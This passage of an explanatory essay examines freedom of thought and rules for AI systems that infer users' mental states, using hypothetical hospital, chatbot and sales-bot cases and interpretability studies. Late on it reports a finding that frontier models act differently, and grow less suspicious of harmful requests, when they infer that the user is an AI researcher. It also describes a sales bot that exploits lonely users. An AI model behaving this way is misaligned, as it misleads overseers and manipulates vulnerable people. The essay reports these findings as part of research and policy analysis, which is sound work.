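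Companies also have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue under them. They ask states to protect human rights, companies to respect them, and both to provide remedies for victims. Shaheed applies the Principles to technology companies and asks them to consider how their products might violate freedom of thought, "including in the hands of third parties". A company that licensed its language model to the housing office would therefore have to consider how the office planned to use it. He also recommends that companies adopt less harmful alternatives, publish regular transparency reports and let independent researchers examine their products.

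ODIHR reached a similar position in 2025. It observes that private companies develop most AI outside democratic oversight, and it wants states to require human rights impact assessments that treat freedom of thought as a right separate from privacy and expression. It also asks states to seek further guidance from UN bodies and to keep the business model of social media out of neurotechnology. In its conclusions, ODIHR writes that unexpressed thoughts "must remain private", which would forbid a great deal if a court took it literally. Its recommendations are much milder and include no general ban on inferring thoughts.

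A government deserves stricter treatment than a company that uses the same model. The man can switch to another chat assistant or stop using one, but his city has only one housing office. The state can also fine him, search his home or lock him up, and it can use court orders or interception to obtain what companies have inferred about him. Shaheed refers to documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicating that the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries collected private records on a scale that might allow them to infer people's thoughts. A company's fairly harmless user model can therefore become dangerous if the state obtains it, even if the company changes nothing.

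National security is also where freedom of thought could add most to existing law. ODIHR points out that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI contain exceptions for national security. Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so it has no such exception. If an intelligence agency used a model to find people with forbidden opinions and put them on a no-fly list, the AI Act might not apply, but Article 18 would. Unfortunately, ODIHR's policy brief does not cover surveillance and military uses, where the right would matter most.

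### Silence and unequal power

One reason to constrain user models is that they can weaken people's control over which thoughts they reveal. A person can normally keep a thought private by not mentioning it, but a model can infer it from what they say about something else. Ligthart and colleagues quote an early defence of this control by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article on privacy held that the common law lets each person decide how far to communicate "his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" to others. In their report *Freedom of Thought* (2024), Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull say any test of freedom of thought should consider which thoughts people share voluntarily and which they share involuntarily, through other people's inferences.

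A sceptic can answer that nobody has ever had this control. The clerk at the housing office could also have read "Great, another form" and concluded that the man was fed up. But he might have noticed her expression and explained that he was joking, or asked for her manager. People usually get some sign that another person is judging them, but the man gets none from the score, so he cannot correct it and does not know which of his words affected it. This is a good argument for telling people about inferences and letting them reply, but it does not show that the inferences should never be made.

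Providers also know far more about their users than users know about them. ODIHR argues that people have little choice but to accept surveillance because so much of their social and working life takes place on large, dominant platforms. Shaheed gives two examples of how companies can use this knowledge. Facebook reportedly claimed that its predictive marketing could identify when children felt "insecure" or "worthless". In Kenya, finance apps allegedly used people's phone data to predict when they were most vulnerable to predatory credit offers.

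Doctors and lawyers also know a lot about their clients, and the law imposes duties of confidentiality and loyalty on them rather than limiting what they can know. The same duties would suit a chat assistant. The inequality in knowledge becomes a stronger reason for absolute protection when a company uses it against the person, as the Kenyan lenders allegedly did. Ligthart would base absolute protection on this kind of exploitation.

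### Do people censor themselves?

If people expect a system to infer their thoughts, they may avoid certain words, then certain subjects, and eventually certain ideas. Pin compares data mining to Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison in which inmates police themselves because a guard might be watching at any time. Inference could make this worse because, unlike someone avoiding a list of banned words, the man does not know what a language model associates with dishonest applicants. He might stop asking the office how much he may earn before he loses his benefit, even though an honest applicant needs to know this.

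The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Marthews and Tucker, for example, found that after the surveillance revelations of 2013, people searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government. Shaheed cites reports that academics in 17 countries of the Middle East and North Africa censor their publications, teaching and public statements, and that Chinese students in Australia also censor themselves. They fear sanctions against themselves and their relatives. He also reports that people change their behaviour when they know they are under surveillance, but his reference is an entry on the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people in a study to act differently because researchers are observing them. That effect is general, so it is weak evidence about software that infers thoughts.

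It is much harder to show that surveillance changes what people think. Shaheed attributes this claim to "some", who suggest that people under thorough digital surveillance first censor what they write, whom they meet and what they read, and eventually alter their thoughts. ODIHR states more confidently that knowing one is watched can influence "what humans think". But the reports from universities and the search data record what people did, and caution could explain much of that. The harm may be more direct for people who have suffered persecution. Shaheed cites a Vice article reporting that survivors of torture would develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress if they learned they were targets of digital surveillance, even in a safe country.

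The academics and students had reason to fear a government. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes may not feel a similar fear, and we cannot infer from these findings how that person would behave. The findings support strict limits on what governments can learn from user models more clearly than they support limits on the models themselves.

### What users say about being modelled

Research on attitudes has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues review earlier studies of socially intelligent machines, in which some people called service robots "creepy" and did not want to trade personal data for a friendlier or more customised robot. In smart homes, people were uncomfortable with camera sensors even after researchers assured them the cameras only detected whether someone was present and stored no images.

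Participants in one study strongly objected to devices that continuously "watch, listen, and record", and said they would prefer AI to draw on existing digital traces, such as their emails, texts, online behaviour or even medical records. Workplace robots that relied only on how a person had used them often raised no privacy concerns. A defender of mental privacy might hope for nearly the opposite preference, because emails and texts can reveal more about someone's thoughts than a sensor that detects whether a room is occupied.

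People may really mind cameras more than inference, in which case the law should hesitate to protect them from something they accept. Or they may be thinking of the email itself and not of what a model could infer from it. The second explanation seems more likely for people who have never seen such inferences about themselves, but that is a guess. Either way, public opinion cannot settle the scope of a human right, particularly one that exists partly to protect people with unpopular thoughts.

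### Can a user consent?

Consent seems like an easy way to reconcile user modeling with freedom of thought. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that nobody may be *compelled* to reveal their thoughts, and a person who agrees to be modeled is not compelled. Someone who asks a chat assistant a question presumably wants it to work out what they mean.

But that agreement covers very little. It does not cover a stored note that he is unemployed and discouraged, or an advertiser's use of that note next month. A general consent to "personalisation" does not solve this, because he cannot know what a model will infer until it has done so. In its discussion of neurotechnology, ODIHR says that consent must be prior, free, informed and real, among other things, and that nobody should assume it. Consent given by accepting an app's terms with one tap would rarely meet that standard.

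Whether consent is free depends on the alternatives. Alegre and Shull want the UN Human Rights Committee to adopt a new general comment listing factors for judging when technology manipulates people unlawfully. The last factor on their list, which ODIHR reproduces, is the "practical ability to say no". The man has that ability with the chat assistant, but he has it with the housing office only if the office offers to process his application without the model and takes no longer to do so.

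Consent cannot be a condition for every inference, because conversations involve other people. Suppose a user asks the assistant why his sister has not replied to his request for a loan, and the assistant suggests that she may be embarrassed because she cannot afford it. The assistant has inferred the thoughts of a woman who has never used it. A friend would have done the same, and a rule requiring her permission would make it impossible to ask for advice about anyone who had not agreed to it. So it makes more sense to require consent for keeping an inference, sharing it or using it for a new purpose than for understanding a message.

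### Usefulness, safety and free expression

Opponents of constraint argue first that these inferences are useful. Wang and colleagues ran design sessions with 26 American practitioners to explore everyday AI that responds to its users' passing states of mind. They also cite work on care for older people which suggests that an assistant should shift from tool to coach to advocate as its user's abilities decline.

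Usefulness cannot justify interfering with an absolute right, but it is a reason not to define interference too broadly. Much of the benefit comes from inferences that last only as long as the conversation. The checklist helped the man even if the assistant forgot his mood a minute later. Care for older people is an exception, because an assistant cannot notice a gradual decline without remembering how the person used to be. A rule against keeping inferences would prevent it from doing so, and consent given before the decline would count for more than usual.

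Suicide prevention is a harder objection. A provider barred from inferring users' mental states can respond to a user who states a plan to die, but not to one who only gives away possessions and says goodbye. Article 4(2) of the Covenant bars states from suspending either the right to life or freedom of thought, so a court cannot resolve an apparent conflict between them just by calling freedom of thought absolute. The two conflict less if freedom of thought prohibits punishment and exploitation rather than inference itself, since offering someone a crisis line is neither punishment nor exploitation. The conflict returns when the provider sends the police to the user's home, and false alarms are common enough to make that a serious step.

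Providers might also invoke their own freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights interprets that freedom very broadly, and Ligthart and colleagues note that it has covered blowing a hunting horn to disrupt a hunt. If a law forbade an assistant to write "You sound upset", the provider could say that the state was dictating its product's words, and users could complain that they had lost information they wanted. A model's output may not count as its provider's expression. Even if it does, the argument mainly concerns what an assistant says to its user, and offers little support for secretly scoring users or selling a score to a landlord. Freedom of expression is also a qualified right, which states can limit to protect other people.

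### Weak accuracy and overuse of the right

Another objection is that current systems are too inaccurate to threaten anyone's inner life. If the housing office's scores are barely better than chance, the office has learned almost nothing about what the man intends.

This weakens his privacy complaint but strengthens his complaint about punishment, because the office may cut his benefit anyway. Shaheed describes an Indian court that imposed a life sentence after accepting a brain test as evidence that the defendant had lied about their memories of a murder. The accuracy of such tests was heavily contested. ODIHR adds that people tend to trust machines more than they trust other people, so officials may follow a poor score without checking it.

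The last objection, from people who value the right, is that applying it too broadly would weaken it. The prohibitions on torture and slavery have authority because they apply to things that almost everyone considers intolerable. If personalised recipes violated a right of the same rank, courts would probably invent exceptions until the right resembled the right to privacy, and those exceptions would also apply to a future victim of forced re-education. Alegre and Shull, who want the right to play a much larger role, accept part of this objection. They write that although the right is absolute, not every interference with our thinking, or influence over it, violates it.

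Caution about applying freedom of thought also has a drawback. Reserving the right for extreme cases has preserved its dignity for decades but helped few people, and Bublitz told Shaheed that it was "the only human right without any real application". The sensible course is to apply it first to governments that penalise people for thoughts a model has attributed to them, including in the name of national security, because its absoluteness is an advantage there. The housing office would be a good defendant, but the chat assistant that detected the man's sarcasm would not. Privacy law can deal with what the assistant's provider does with the conversation afterwards, unless the provider begins to exploit him.

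## How would a rule on mental-state inference apply to real systems?

Freedom of thought would forbid few everyday uses of AI, so most systems that infer mental states need a more detailed rule. A legislature could write one into data protection, employment or consumer law. In August 2026, Horiuchi, of Rikkyo University's education department, proposed a source-neutral rule, which would cover inferences from both text and brain recordings. It would add duties where a brain device brings its own risks, but would not create a new human right.

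Suppose a nurse is looking for a job. She writes her cover letters with a spelling assistant, keeps a mood journal on her phone and talks to a chat assistant at night. A hospital buys a score of her emotional stability from a screening firm, whose software reads her old social media posts. An online shop's sales bot infers that she is lonely and uses this to sell her a subscription.

### What the rule covers

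The rule applies when three conditions hold. First, software produces or materially shapes a representation, such as a score, a label or an internal state that changes a system's replies. Second, someone presents the representation, or a system uses it, as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or decides, or of their psychological disposition. Third, someone could reasonably link it to an identifiable person.

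The rule would still apply if the shop called its loneliness estimate an "engagement score" or showed that the estimate was wrong. It would not cover a recruiter's own impression of the nurse, statistics about nurses in general, or a heart-rate reading that nobody uses to infer anxiety.

A law that names mental-state inference might make weak science seem officially credible. Horiuchi replies that the rule is "not a licence to believe". The rule makes someone examine the method behind a score, and a hospital or court may have to reject the score as a result.

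Duties arise at three stages (input, attribution and use), and earlier duties continue to apply at later stages. Before the software produces a score, the screening firm must give notice and collect only the data it needs. Once the software attributes a mental state to the nurse, she gains the right to see and correct that attribution, and the firm must limit how long it keeps the score and who receives it. When the hospital uses the score, it becomes responsible for that use. Compliance at a later stage cannot repair an earlier failure, so the nurse's consent to the hospital's use would not excuse the firm for secretly gathering her posts.

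The firm also has to record how it obtained the score, because a method calibrated in a clinic may not work in recruitment. The provider of the underlying language model does not have to validate every customer's use of it, but it has more duties if it markets the model for screening applicants.

If the score is wrong, the hospital may turn down a nurse who is steady, but an accurate score can also harm her if someone uses it to expose a secret or find a weakness. Greater accuracy makes mistakes less likely but makes the score more useful to anyone who wants to exploit her. Horiuchi therefore requires both evidence that the method works and limits on secrecy, purpose and access, and does not let an organisation substitute one for the other.

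### The seven questions

A regulator or company would ask these questions in order:

1. Do the three conditions hold?
2. Does the system infer a mental state and automatically act on it, without valid consent, in a way that could override or redirect the person's bodily action, treatment, communication or an important choice?
3. Is any part of the process hidden from the person?
4. Does the result feed into a major decision, for instance about work, education, insurance, credit, health care or policing?
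5. Would refusal cost the person a great deal, because the organisation controls something important and there is no equivalent alternative?
6. Does the case involve an invasive device, close integration with the body, continuous monitoring, exposure of a core attribute to third parties, or someone who is vulnerable because of age, health or dependence on an institution?
7. Could an intervention foreseeably go wrong in a way that is serious and hard to reverse?

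If the answer to question 1 is no, the inquiry ends. If the answer to question 2 is yes, the system is carrying out what Horiuchi calls a non-consensual closed-loop intervention, which leads directly to a presumptive prohibition.

The rule would also prohibit an inference that meets three conditions together. The inference must be hidden or refusing it must put the person at a disadvantage, it must concern a core attribute, and it must either feed into a major decision or serve personalised manipulation. Core attributes include mental health, religious or political commitment, intentions, and personality judgments that reveal a vulnerability, but not every preference or momentary reaction. Personalised manipulation means adapting to an inferred weakness in order to impair someone's considered choice.

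If neither route applies, the answers place the system in one of three tiers, each of which adds to the duties below it:

- **Tier 1** is the default. The provider explains what the system infers and how uncertain it is, allows deletion, and by default passes nothing to third parties.
- **Tier 2** follows from a "yes" to question 6. The provider needs explicit and renewable permission, has to test the system on different groups, and must offer a way to correct the result or pause the system.
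- **Tier 3** follows from a "yes" to question 4, 5 or 7. The organisation has to validate the system for its actual use and submit to independent review. Where it makes a major decision, a human must have the authority to depart from the score.

The prohibition is presumptive, so an organisation can seek an exception. It must show legal authority, necessity, proportionality and the lack of a less restrictive method, and it must obtain independent authorisation. Article 18 of the Covenant should still rule out any exception that would let a state agency punish people for inferred thoughts.

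### Five systems and their answers

The table is based on the assumption that the mood journal keeps everything on the nurse's phone, and that the chat assistant tells users it looks for distress and responds by showing a crisis line.

| Question | Spelling assistant | Mood journal | Distress flag | Secret hospital score | Open hospital score | Sales bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditions hold? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
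| 2. Closed loop without consent? | – | No | No | No | No | Only if the purchase is important |
| 3. Hidden? | – | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Major decision? | – | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Costly to refuse? | – | No | No | Yes | Depends on the alternative | No |
| 6. Heightened risk? | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Serious error in an intervention? | – | No | No | No | No | No |
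| Result | Outside the rule | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Presumptively prohibited | Tier 3 or presumptively prohibited | Presumptively prohibited if loneliness is a core attribute |

The spelling assistant falls outside the rule because correcting "recieve" involves no inference about the nurse's mental state. If its developer used her typing history to build a depression profile, the answer to question 1 would change. The mood journal would move to Tier 2 if it sent her results to a therapist, because that would disclose information about her mental health.

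The distress flag reaches Tier 2 because people in a crisis are often vulnerable because of their health. Showing a crisis line does not count as a closed-loop intervention, since Horiuchi exempts generic safety alerts and small wording changes. If the assistant called the police, a false alarm could do serious harm, so the system would belong in Tier 3. It is less clear whether a missed suicidal message also counts as an error under question 7. If it does, almost every distress detector belongs in Tier 3.

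Tier 2's permission requirement is also awkward here, because it would let a suicidal user switch the detector off. A provider could run the detector without permission only if it had a specific legal basis and evidence that nothing less intrusive would work. A statute that requires chatbots to respond to suicidal messages might supply the legal basis.

The rule presumptively prohibits the secret hospital score because it is a hidden inference about a core attribute, used in a decision about a job. Telling applicants about the score does not necessarily make it permissible. If the hospital drops anyone who declines to be scored, refusing means losing the chance at the job, and the same prohibition applies. The score falls in Tier 3 only if the hospital offers an equivalent way to apply without it. Horiuchi puts a similar employment score in Tier 3 without discussing refusal. That placement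 fits the rule only if applicants have such an alternative or if emotional instability is not a core attribute. The hospital might also argue that applicants can apply to other hospitals instead, and the rule does not settle whether that counts as an adequate alternative.

The sales bot adjusts its pitch automatically, but buying a cheap subscription is hardly the important choice that question 2 requires. The bot is therefore prohibited only if loneliness is a core attribute. Loneliness reveals a vulnerability, but it may pass within a week. If it does not qualify, the bot drops all the way to Tier 1, where the shop's main breach would be failing to give notice, an odd result for a system built to exploit lonely people. Horiuchi would probably avoid this result by treating loneliness as core, since he lists secret vulnerability profiling for coercive persuasion among the practices he would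 prohibit.

### A right to reasonable inferences

An older proposal, made by Wachter and Mittelstadt in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), would make organisations justify their inferences. They argued that EU data protection law gives people some control over the data that go into a system but very little over how the system evaluates those data. They called inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker in practice.

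The right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference can be high-risk because it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation. It can also be high-risk because it is a prediction or opinion that is hard to verify, and someone uses it for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Before drawing such an inference, the organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
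2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

The hospital would have to explain why a nurse's old posts are a fair basis for judging her, and why emotional stability matters for the job. It might be able to show that stability matters, but it would struggle to show that judgments based on posts are reliable. In the Facebook study by Peters and Matz, ratings by language models accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences in people's own personality scores.

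A right to correct the posts themselves would not help her. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who accepts that an employer has recorded their work history accurately but disputes the employer's inference that it shows poor integrity.

The law has changed since 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats inferences about an identifiable person as personal data, and that its *SCHUFA* judgment extended protection to scores from a third party that a decision-maker relies on heavily. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2025) argues that the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate already covers inferences, though the courts have not ruled on this. Existing law may therefore provide some of the protection that the proposed right would,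 but it still does not generally require organisations to justify an inference in advance.

Critics also find the word "reasonable" too vague. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) objects that the test may be subjective and that companies should remain free to draw business inferences. It favours a right to negotiate with a human instead. The three required explanations make the test less vague than this objection suggests, and a rejected applicant has little bargaining power. But organisations and applicants could still disagree about what makes a purpose acceptable.

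### Rules limited to neural data

A rule that protects only neural data, as some American statutes do, would not cover any of the five systems, because each works from text. It would apply if the journal inferred the nurse's mood from a headband or the hospital tested applicants with a headset.

| System | Source-neutral rule | Right to reasonable inferences | Neural-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
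| Spelling assistant | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Mood journal | Basic duties | Probably outside, if the developer never receives the data | Outside |
| Distress flag | Permission, testing and a way to pause it | Provider must justify the inference | Outside |
| Hospital score, secret | Presumptively prohibited | Hospital must justify it in advance, which would end the secrecy | Outside |
| Hospital score, open | Independent review, or a prohibition if refusal is costly | Hospital must justify it, and would probably fail on reliability | Outside |
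| Sales bot | Prohibited if loneliness is core | Shop must justify it, and could hardly defend the purpose | Outside |

The right to reasonable inferences handles the sales bot better than the source-neutral rule does, because it applies if an inference invades the nurse's privacy, whether or not loneliness is classified as a core attribute. The source-neutral rule better protects someone who cannot realistically refuse, and it covers automatic interventions on the body, which a duty to justify inferences would not stop by itself.

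Defenders of neural-data rules say that brain devices threaten a person's body and control over it in ways that text analysis cannot, and that a common rule could give this threat too little weight. In reply, Horiuchi compares two identical employment scores, one from brain signals and one from text, and puts both in Tier 3. He then adds one feature at a time to the neural version. An invasive sensor brings duties on bodily safety and removal, close integration with the body brings duties to keep the device working, and the capacity to intervene automatically requires an emergency stop. These added duties address the risks specific to brain devices, while the text score remains subject to the Tier 3 rules.

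Neural data are not always better evidence. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, reports best accuracies of 78.3 and 83.2 per cent for systems choosing between two options, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Those systems combined several trials from cooperative participants who imagined content the researchers had specified. The review concludes that such reconstructions are not suitable as evidence of memory or intent, and suggests basing safeguards on consent and purpose.

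### Thresholds without data

Nobody has tested whether the seven questions sort systems sensibly. Horiuchi concedes this, calls the thresholds provisional, and accepts that experience might favour two or four tiers over three. He also admits that companies may classify their systems strategically. For example, a hospital could report that its score played only a minor part in hiring, and so answer "no" to question 4. As a partial remedy, he would require organisations to keep the evidence for each answer, such as how much weight the score carried.

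Researchers could measure whether independent review reduces wrongful rejections, but more data would not settle whether a secret inference should be considered worse than an open one, because that is a moral judgment.

The dispute over core attributes matters more, because calling an attribute core can by itself move a system from Tier 1 to a prohibition. Some scholars would give up such categories because AI might infer almost anything from almost any data. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions that conclusion and points out that data categories survived similar fears about linked databases in the 1970s and 1980s. That is a good reason to keep a list of core attributes, but it does not determine whether loneliness belongs on it.

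The rule covers intentions, so it applies fairly clearly to an employer that secretly scores an employee as 80 per cent likely to resign and then withholds a promotion from her. The rule would presumptively prohibit the inference because it is hidden, concerns an intention and affects her job, even though the employer used only office records.

### Finding a user model that nobody wrote down

The hospital's score is a number in a file, but the sales bot may never produce a score. If the shop built the bot on a language model, the estimate that the nurse is lonely might exist only as a pattern in the numbers the model computes during the conversation. In theory, Horiuchi's rule covers such a pattern, since a momentary state of the system can count if it guides an immediate action. A regulator would still have to show that the pattern exists and that the bot uses it.

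Researchers can now partly read a model's internal states. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the user from the internal states of Llama models. To find out what a Llama model assumed about users' gender in real conversations, they had the model write imaginary biographies and obituaries of those users. The decoder's answers matched the model's assumptions 73 per cent of the time. The decoder identified users' actual gender with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the Llama model directly. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a related method that also reveals information models fail to report about themselves.

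*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 user attributes, including emotional state and intent, in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One copy of a model processed a conversation, and the researchers compressed its internal state into 128 numbers. They inserted these numbers into a second copy that had not received the conversation, and trained the connection until that copy gave the same answers about the user as the first.

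The researchers then edited the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78 per cent of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21 per cent when they edited the original internal state. It also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes, so the edits were far from precise. Changing the model's estimate of a user's intent affected whether it refused the same request. This is good evidence that a hidden estimate of a mental state can affect what a system does.

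Artificial tests can also mislead auditors. The team trained detectors on examples of users who announced their attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these detectors scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar examples, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on estimates that the models formed in natural conversations. The method finds only what researchers decide to look for, and loneliness was not among the 13 attributes. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model from another company may not have.

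*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no fixed list. The team, at Anthropic, trained one model to describe Claude's internal state in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had treated the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The team then found faulty training data that explained the behaviour.

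However, these descriptions often contain false details. Their general themes are more reliable, especially when they recur. The team backed up its case studies with other methods, such as inspecting the training data, but it could not check a description directly against what a model "really" believes, because nobody can observe that. Choi and colleagues doubt that a model's true representation of a user is even well defined. A regulator could treat a description containing the word "lonely" as a lead, but not as proof against the shop.

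A detector may also pick up only the customer's wording, as the Llama-2 probes may have done. To check for this, *How High Is 0.6?* proposes comparing its score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input allows. Suppose a loneliness detector scores 0.80, a program that only counts words scores 0.78 and the ceiling is 0.90:

(0.80 − 0.78) ÷ (0.90 − 0.78) ≈ 0.17

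The detector recovered only about a sixth of what the word count missed, so its high score is weak evidence of a hidden user model.

If a regulator did find that a shop's bot was inferring loneliness, ordering the shop to tell the bot to ignore it might not work. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how unstated clues about race, gender and age shifted film recommendations in five models. Larger internal signals went with larger shifts, with correlations of up to .87. Removing the signal often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. But the researchers' ability to remove one attribute's influence without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

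### Regulating what the system does

Behaviour may be easier to test than internal states. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues write in *user awareness in frontier models* that leading models can report less confidence about their own behaviour, and be less suspicious of harmful requests, when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that outsiders can infer parts of a hidden user profile from an agent's visible choices. A regulator could send the sales bot two sets of test customers who differ only in signs of loneliness, and compare how hard it pushes the subscription on each.

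That test would show that lonely customers get a different pitch, but not whether the bot inferred loneliness or merely reacted to phrases such as "quiet week". The difference hardly matters to the nurse, but it could determine whether the three conditions hold under the source-neutral rule. The definition of manipulation causes a similar problem because it requires a design meant to exploit a weakness, and a bot trained on sales figures could learn to exploit one without anyone intending it.

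Horiuchi calls a law that regulates only harmful activities the most serious alternative to his own proposal. He agrees that lawmakers should prefer it wherever they can define the harmful act directly and make someone responsible for it. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act is a precedent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it regulates how companies use some inferences but not whether they may create them. For the sales bot, a direct ban on exploiting lonely customers would be easier to enforce than a rule about what the bot inferred.

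The hospital score is different because it can cause trouble before anyone acts on it. The screening firm could sell it to ten other hospitals, none of which would know how the firm produced it or that the nurse disputes it. A ban on unfair hiring would give her a claim only after she was rejected and learned the reason. Duties to record the method, limit transfers and let her challenge the score would apply earlier. Horiuchi claims only this "narrow additionality" for his rule, and accepts that it should add nothing where existing law already imposes the same duty.
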